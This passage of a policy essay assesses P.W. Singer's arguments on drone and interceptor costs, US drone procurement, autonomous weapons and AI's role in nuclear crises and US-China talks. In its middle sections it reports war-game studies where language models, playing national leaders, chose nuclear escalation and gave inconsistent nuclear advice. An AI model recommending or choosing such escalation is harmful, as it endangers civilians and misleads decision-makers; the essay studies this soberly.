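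Singer thinks the numbers are even worse on defence. When 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, NATO sent up F-35s, F-16s and radar planes, and shot down four drones with missiles costing $1.6 million each. Drones of that type can cost as little as $10,000. The US Army planned to acquire 50,000 drones in 2026, or 1.25% of Ukraine's four million.

That last comparison is between one American service in peacetime and a whole country fighting for its survival. Most of Ukraine's drones are also small, short-range models that a pilot steers through a camera, and many couldn't cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. An American force in the Pacific would need more drones than it has, but probably not four million short-range ones.

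Singer also lists the missiles that the US Navy reportedly fired in defending against the Houthis. The sum is easy to do:

- 120 SM-2 missiles at $2.1 million each cost $252 million.
- 80 SM-6 missiles at $3.9 million each cost $312 million.
- 20 SM-3 missiles at $9.6 million each cost $192 million.

In total, the 220 missiles cost $756 million, or about $3.4 million each. That figure excludes the cost of running the ships and any other weapons they fired. It also doesn't account for how many Houthi drones and missiles the Navy stopped, what those cost, or what they would have hit. It doesn't show how long factories will take to replace the missiles either, which might matter more than the money if a war with China began before they were replaced.

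The SM-3s on Singer's list are also a problem. He introduces the list by saying that the Houthis were using the "same cheap tech" as the Russian drones over Poland. But the SM-3 is built to hit ballistic missiles above the atmosphere and can't shoot down a propeller drone. A quarter of the total therefore went toward stopping ballistic missiles, for which there is no cheap defense yet.

### A carrier against speedboats

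Singer's most extreme cost comparisons come from the Caribbean, where American forces were blowing up motorboats that they said were smuggling drugs for a Venezuelan cartel. He calculates that the American fleet cost at least $40 billion to buy, about 5,000 times the price of the boats. He also says that each American drone cost 66,000 times what the cartel paid each man the drones killed. He gets that figure by dividing the $33 million price of an aircraft that can fly for years by a $500 wage for one trip.

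A fairer comparison counts what the operation uses up. By Singer's figures, the drone costs about $3,500 an hour to fly, so a ten-hour patrol costs $35,000, 70 times the wage. The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford cost $12.9 billion to build. Spread over a 50-year life, that is about $700,000 a day, which adds less than a tenth to the $8 million a day the ship costs to run.

Singer concedes that the ships and aircraft will serve long after the operation ends, and answers that "this is how we are using the investment". He didn't need the inflated ratios, because fairer ones also support his case. The 21 boats destroyed by then were worth at most $8.4 million, even if priced as new. Running the Ford for a 90-day stay would cost $720 million, about 85 times as much, not counting missiles.

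Five days later, *Sinking speedboats with a supercarrier* (Defense One, 2025) repeated the concession and predicted that Donald Trump would soon have to bring the fleet home or escalate. Singer argued that a government that spends vastly more than its enemy starts to feel that time is running out. American forces later raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The raid supports Singer's forecast, but the two options he gave covered most of what could have happened, and the raid doesn't show that the cost of the fleet was the reason for it.

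### What an interceptor protects

Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defence officer, makes the most direct challenge to this way of counting in the Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, though he doesn't mention Singer. He argues that the price of an interceptor, a missile that shoots down incoming weapons, should be compared with the loss it prevents. In October 2024 Iran fired 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in one night. If a tenth had hit cities, twenty 750-kilogram warheads would have exploded among civilians. Mitchell adds that good air defences keep enemy aircraft away altogether, a benefit that isn't included in a count of missiles fired.

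Wes Rumbaugh makes a similar case in CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*. The Navy's missiles were protecting a route that carried about 10% of the world's seaborne trade in 2023. Ships also must fight with what they loaded in port, and captains load for the worst threat they might meet. Cheap defences can be risky. When the destroyer Gravely used its rapid-fire gun on a Houthi cruise missile, the missile came within a mile of the ship before the gun stopped it.

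Mitchell puts the price of a destroyer at $2.5 billion. At that price, the missiles were worth their $756 million cost if they lowered the chance of losing one destroyer by about 30 percentage points, even without counting the crew or any merchant ships.

The value of a ship limits how much is worth spending to defend it, but doesn't justify spending that much when something cheaper would work. The ship can also run out of missiles. Suppose a destroyer has 90 interceptors, and each one destroys a drone. If an attacker sends 100 drones at $10,000 each, it spends $1 million to empty the ship's launchers, and ten drones are still coming. This is the strongest part of Singer's case, and it is stronger still in a war with China, which he thinks could fire millions of munitions.

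The critics concede much of this argument. Mitchell agrees that using a Patriot missile on a $500 drone is unsustainable and wants cheaper weapons for that job, but he fears that the Pentagon will apply the same logic to ballistic missiles. Rumbaugh admits that the United States can't afford to "play catch" with the Houthis forever, and says that air defence gives it time to end the threat in some other way. The United States tried to do so with the $5 billion campaign, but the attacks later resumed.

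A cheap weapon's advantage may not last, either. A Hoover Institution publication notes that the French hoped to make British battleships obsolete in the late nineteenth century with swarms of small torpedo boats. The British responded with quick-firing guns and the destroyer, a new kind of ship built to hunt the boats.

### LUCAS and the drone orders

The day after "The awful arithmetic" appeared, the American command for the Middle East announced that it had deployed the US military's first squadron of one-way attack drones, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The drone, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS), flies into its target and explodes. It is a copy of the Iranian Shahed-136. Simkins (2026) reported in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* that American forces first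 used it in combat on 28 February 2026, in the war with Iran.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, said the United States had "flipped the cost curve". The Pentagon made the same claim in a November press release, which Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reproduced in part. The Pentagon had sent the Middle East more than 25,000 systems that year for about $782 million, nearly the price of Singer's 220 naval missiles. That is a real change, but about 24,000 of the systems were for stopping drones, and only some 1,300 were one-way attack drones. The Pentagon didn't say how many enemy drones the new defences had shot down or at what cost, and without those figures no one can tell whether the curve has flipped. LUCAS makes attacking cheaper but doesn't help a ship that is running out of interceptors.

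Others saw the new drones as a sign of how far behind the United States was. Price (2026), in *As small attack drones become vital in warfare*, described the country as trying to catch up with Russia and China. Both readings can be right, because the military fielded LUCAS remarkably fast but did so by copying a weapon that Russia had been firing at Ukraine for years.

More orders are on the way. The Army is working out how to use LUCAS against targets such as warships (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries*). That would make the drone much more relevant to China. In November the company Machina won $9 million to show that it can build the drones in robotic factories near the front (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*).

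The biggest purchase of small attack drones is the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which makes companies compete in trials called Gauntlets. In *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, Harper (2026) reported about 30,000 drones ordered after the first trial, plans for 60,000 more after the second, and a goal of over 200,000 by 2027. The drones' range has improved. Only 24% of those in the first trial flew 10 kilometres, while all 11 models in the second trial's long-distance test reached 15.

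Deliveries are slower. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that the programme's public tracker listed a smaller order, 22,320 drones, and on 25 August showed 13,440 delivered. The companies were supposed to finish within four and a half months, but after more than five, only three of the eleven had finished. Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts made outside China, since the law forbids the military to use Chinese ones. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, so the drones delivered would last it about a day and a half.

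### Eight bottlenecks

The figure of 9,000 a day comes from *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer. Steckler sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight bottlenecks: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Several of his cases resemble those in Singer's 2015 testimony.

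The best example is Replicator, a programme the Pentagon started in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. By its August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it had to use the military services' money and existing contracts, and a committee of officers from the services chose the aircraft. Politics is another obstacle. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, but Congress keeps blocking it. Singer had warned senators that the military would get no new systems unless they let it retire old ones.

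The LUCAS drone shows that the system can work. Its maker, SpektreWorks, which has perhaps fifteen employees, got a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was in combat less than a year later. Steckler calls this a promising victory, but he doesn't know whether such a small company can build the drones in large numbers.

He also describes obstacles that better purchasing wouldn't remove. The best image-recognition software that fits on a drone performs about 30% worse than the laboratory version, and nearly all the drones in Ukraine still depend on a human pilot. The Army spent a decade pairing Apache helicopters with a drone called the Shadow, which couldn't take off as quickly or fly in the same weather, and some units left their Shadows at home. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain put off installing AI software because of doubts about using it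 in combat. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, a RAND paper from April, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that the Pentagon must change its doctrine, training, organization and culture as well as its equipment. They think large numbers of cheap drones could then help the United States deter or defeat a major power with bigger forces. Singer and Neller had made much the same argument about people and training a year earlier.

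Steckler would keep some of the obstacles to buying weapons, including testing. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74%, which he thinks will put soldiers at risk and make them trust new weapons less. Singer had also complained in 2015 about mass orders for untested weapons. Testing makes it harder to buy cheap drones quickly, so Steckler would match the amount of testing to the weapon. Ukraine approves some drones in two weeks and stops using the ones that fail, but an expensive autonomous aircraft may need years of trials.

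Singer expects a war with China would remove most of the bottlenecks. The shortage of parts would remain, because so many of them come from China.

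## How Singer thinks an AI arms race could lead to war, 2024–2026

In April 2024 Singer wrote that machines had begun to choose what and whom to attack. His examples in Defense One's *The AI revolution is already here* came from two American partners. Ukraine had the Saker Scout, a drone that can find and attack 64 types of Russian military object by itself, so it still works where jamming cuts off the pilot. Israel had the Gospel, which picks out buildings in Gaza to bomb, and Lavender, which scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to Hamas. Israeli soldiers had described both systems to +972 Magazine. (The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants.)

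### Autonomous weapons and the people behind them

Activists and diplomats had spent about a decade trying to ban such weapons in advance. Singer thinks they failed because "the tech is just too darn useful", and says every major military is working on its own versions. Usefulness explains a lot of the difference from 1995, when governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely. Those lasers would have added little to an army's power, while a drone that keeps working when jammed solves a problem Ukraine has every day.

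Diplomacy since then fits his view. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a declaration on responsible military AI in Seoul in 2024, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed one. The United States and China both declined, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, though these declarations ask for much less than a ban.

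Singer insists that people are still responsible for what the machines do. Someone in the Israeli military decided how many civilian deaths to accept in a strike, and someone decided that a reported error rate of 10% was good enough for Lavender, a system that reportedly marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. If that rate held for all of them, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. Singer draws a comparison with driverless-car companies that try to escape blame when their cars kill people.

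The argument works well for choices like the error rate, but less well for a single strike. Singer says that neither the machine nor its operator can explain why it chose a target, and it is hard to blame an operator for a mistake nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons could leave no one we can fairly hold responsible. Kanaka Rajan and her co-authors warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that these weapons also erode human oversight. Singer wants rules that force designers and users to take more care, but he doesn't say how a court should divide blame among a programmer, a commander and a soldier with a few seconds to approve a target.

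### Why no leader would let AI decide on a launch

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, June 2026), Singer applies the same idea, that people make the decisions that matter, to nuclear war. He argues that no government will let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but that AI is making people more likely to launch them.

He starts with technical limits. A launch system would have to withstand an enemy who feeds it false data, which AI systems have always found difficult, and nobody can train it on real nuclear wars between two armed powers because there haven't been any. Then there is the law. An American defence act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the wording quoted by Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and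 China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

Singer concedes that technology improves and that governments can change or ignore laws, so he relies mostly on leaders' self-interest. He says presidents wouldn't let AI choose a Supreme Court nominee and certainly wouldn't give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less likely to give it up. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party leader, has the authority to launch. Singer thinks Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would ever have considered the alternative.

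He also thinks militaries have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and AI helped them sort through the possibilities. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually picked beforehand. Singer compares choosing targets in a war like the one with Iran to finding a needle in a moving haystack, and using nuclear weapons to setting the haystack on fire. He adds that nuclear decisions don't appear in the PLA procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues collected. That is weak evidence, because the PLA would be unlikely to advertise for such a system.

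Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in the mid-1980s, complicates this argument. Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the high command went dead, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a bunker. They could send up rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The Soviets considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

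Perimeter therefore supports Singer's narrow point, since people kept the last step. But it also shows that leaders will hand over much of the decision beforehand if they fear dying before they can make it. (Dwight Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons for a similar reason.) That fear grows as warning times shrink, and Singer argues later in the same article that they are shrinking. If he is right, he should be less confident that leaders will always keep machines out.

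### What the 95 percent measures

Singer's main example of misplaced worry is a study from King's College London. He says, not quite accurately, that language models in the study "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time".

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Occasionally the program replaced a move with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only that side was told it was an accident.

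In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The 95% is therefore a share of games, not of decisions. King's College London confusingly described it as the share of scenarios in which the models threatened nuclear strikes. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because the accident rule pushed them there and once because Gemini chose it deliberately.

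The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. Twelve games had deadlines, which made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all its games with deadlines but in only 17% of the others. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, though this may partly reflect models playing to win a game that rewarded aggression.

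Singer is right that the study can't be used to estimate how likely an AI-launched nuclear war is, but Payne doesn't claim that it can. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and he is more concerned with their use in analysis and advice.

### Advice to a leader who keeps the decision

Singer briefly discusses AI advice, saying that leaders wouldn't "blindly follow" it against their own judgement. That is probably true, but advice usually works by shaping that judgement.

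In 1983 a Soviet warning system showed Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov that the United States had fired five missiles. He decided it was a false alarm because a real attack would have involved far more. The system was dangerous even though it had no authority to launch anything. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gives another example in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. In the 1980s the Soviets built VRYAN, a computer system to estimate the chance of a surprise American attack from signs such as stocks in blood banks. KGB officers earned credit for filing reports, so they filled VRYAN with worthless ones.

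Language models would give less consistent advice than their fluent answers suggest. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, asking each version of a question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these GLM answers recommended threats. Models gave the same answer all five times to an escalation question in only 43% of cases. Three models gave nuclear answers more often when the question also said that the state's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as an option.

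A president could therefore get different advice depending on which model the staff used, how they phrased the question and whether they asked twice. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested how a human leader responds to such advice, so its effect is unknown. But Singer worries elsewhere in his article that leaders in a crisis "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. If they do, an AI that drafts those ideas could strongly influence what they decide.

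Leo Keay is more hopeful in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. He ran hundreds of simulations of crises such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tended to come when one side was about to lose the regional war, not when its survival was in doubt, and was usually limited. Keay thinks AI can help leaders by showing them many ways a crisis might go. He agrees with Singer that people will make the decision, but expects AI to change how they think about it.

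### Why Singer thinks an AI race is worse than earlier ones

Singer describes three ways AI makes people more likely to choose war, starting with the arms race. In any arms race, each side's build-up frightens the other, and both can end up feeling less safe. He thinks AI makes this worse because leaders believe even a small lag could be fatal.

Singer contrasts the AI race with two earlier arms races. Between 1908 and 1912 Britain launched 29 capital ships, the biggest warships of the day, and Germany launched 17, or 59% as many. Germany still fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. Today China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads, 16% of America's 3,700. Singer thinks no leader would tolerate having 59% of a rival's AI capability, let alone 16%. He also thinks a leader whose military AI was "85% better" than the enemy's might feel invincible.

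Those percentages are hard to reconcile. If one side is 85% better, the other is 54% as good, which is close to the ratio of German to British ships. Britain had launched 71% more ships than Germany and did not feel invincible. The warhead figures don't help much either. China can deter the United States because enough of its missiles would probably survive an attack, and once enough would survive, the ratio of warheads matters less. An AI lead would be decisive if it let one country find and destroy all the other's missiles and submarines, but Singer doesn't argue that it would.

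Singer also says leaders fear that a lag in AI would be permanent, because an AI that pulls ahead might keep improving until nobody can catch it. He says this fear does damage whether or not it is justified. Still, this is a big change from 2009, when he said that no first-mover advantage in technology is permanent, and he doesn't explain why AI might be the exception. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years, and the Soviet Union still caught up. Even Singer's example of panic, the American reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model, came from finding that China was closer behind than expected.

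His last reason is that nobody knows the best way to use AI. Navies in a battleship race could count ships, but governments now have to guess whether it is better to build the most advanced models or spread existing ones through their forces.

There is good evidence that leaders talk the way Singer describes. The US National Security Strategy says AI "will decide the future", and Lonergan quotes Donald Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". It is harder to know whether they would risk a war over AI.

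### Is it an arms race?

Scharre thinks the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" in AI rather than an arms race, and points out that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget. He thinks working out how to use a new technology matters most, and that the first country to get it may not be the best at this. Singer made the same point about tanks in 2009.

The budget share is a useful corrective, but it doesn't settle the argument. One percent of a roughly $900 billion budget is still about $9 billion a year, and private companies pay for most advanced AI development. An arms race also depends on whether each country is reacting to the other, which one country's budget can't show.

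Singh (2026) points out in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that the Pentagon uses the term without such doubts. Its January 2026 strategy refers to "the AI arms race" in a passage about system architecture. Singh objects that outsiders can't measure who is winning, and that the numbers come from companies that profit from the race.

Scharre and Singer disagree more about what to call the competition than about its danger. Scharre also fears an arms race in speed, in which each military gives machines more control because the other might do so first. This could end in a "flash war" that escalates too fast for people to stop, much as automated trading has caused sudden stock-market crashes. Militaries have no equivalent to a stock exchange's power to halt trading. Scharre thinks fighting at that speed is decades away.

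### Misjudging the enemy

Singer also worries that AI will make it harder to judge an enemy correctly. Militaries, including the PLA, already train to deceive each other's AI. Fake images spread quickly in a crisis, and Singer says American and Pakistani leaders have both reacted to AI-generated ones and shared them. Military AI can also be wrong because data from the last war may be a poor guide to the next.

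But Singer thinks overconfident people are the bigger risk, especially while a weapon is new. Before 1914, many leaders believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, which encouraged them to move quickly. The same technologies turned out to favour the defender, which led to four years of trench warfare. Singer hears a similar belief today, that AI gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. Governments also can't count an enemy's AI the way they count ships, and they have often miscounted even the weapons they could count. In the 1950s, Americans feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and neither existed.

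This is the strongest part of the article. Scharre independently makes the same point about measurement. A country can see that its rival has twice as many tanks, but it may have to fight to find out whose drone software is better. Payne's games are a small example, because accidents occurred in 86% of them and the other side could not tell an accident from an attack.

AI could also reduce some of this uncertainty. Scharre notes that American intelligence saw Russia preparing to invade Ukraine in 2022 and warned allies, and that drones now make it hard for either army there to gather troops for a surprise assault. If AI improves surveillance further, it may reduce the temptation to strike first. He says he can see arguments on both sides.

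### Fewer minutes to decide

The last of Singer's three dangers is speed. A boost-glide weapon rides a rocket to high speed, then separates and glides towards its target through the upper atmosphere, turning as it goes. Singer names Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and America's Dark Eagle as examples. He says leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and respond, and that these weapons cut that to under ten minutes because defenders detect them late.

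He is roughly right about ground-based radar, which can't detect objects below the horizon. A glider at an altitude of 40 km comes into view about 700 km away and, at 6 km per second, covers that distance in two minutes. An intercontinental ballistic warhead flies so much higher that a radar could detect it from around 3,500 km away, which gives about ten minutes of warning.

However, countries with early-warning satellites don't have to wait for radar to detect a glider, because the satellites can detect the heat of the large rocket that launches it. Cameron Tracy and David Wright modelled glider flights in 2020 and found that existing satellites could also track the hot glider for most of its journey. They found that a ballistic missile on a low path could cover an intercontinental distance faster than a glider. So a glider fired at the United States from Russia wouldn't reduce the total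 warning to less than ten minutes.

Because a glider can turn, defenders may not know where it is going, and they can't use radar to check a satellite warning until very late. This is a serious problem because a second kind of sensor is the best protection against a false alarm like Petrov's, but it is different from the problem Singer describes. Short flight times mostly come from short distances. In 1983, American ballistic missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets in about ten minutes. Gliders don't require AI either, since the US Air Force flew an experimental one in 1959.

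### What to limit

Singer proposes improving defences to make striking first less attractive, and teaching political and military leaders what AI can and can't do. On arms control, he wants governments to limit hypersonic weapons such as gliders and stop pursuing "purely symbolic" measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

Education costs little and is hard to object to. Defences are riskier because they can drive an arms race. Vladimir Putin, for example, presented the Avangard glider as Russia's answer to American missile defence. Limits on gliders would at least cover objects that inspectors can count. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, covered Avangard, and Russia showed it to American inspectors in 2019. But the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and it never included China.

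Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Singer's. The University of Pennsylvania institute thinks agreements about AI in nuclear systems may have a better chance than other nuclear or AI agreements. A pledge that requires no sacrifice from leaders may be symbolic, as Singer says, but leaders might sign it for that reason and then negotiate the details.

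American and Chinese experts have been trying to supply those details. In May, CNAS (2026) urged Washington to move talks on AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts and extend them to conventional weapons. In September, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both governments mean the same thing by it.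 Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Trump and Xi decided in Beijing in May to start an official AI dialogue, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). But the American account of the summit included plans to hold another exchange by November and set up a channel for AI incidents, and the Chinese account included a statement that AI must stay under human control. Lonergan sees these steps as confidence-building, meant to keep an accident from looking like an attack. She stresses that they are not arms control, because they limit no weapons and include no way to check compliance.

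The incident channel would address Singer's worry about miscalculation better than his own proposal to limit hypersonic weapons, provided officials answer calls on it. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls on the existing military hotline. Baptista and Chen cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who says Chinese officials won't talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.
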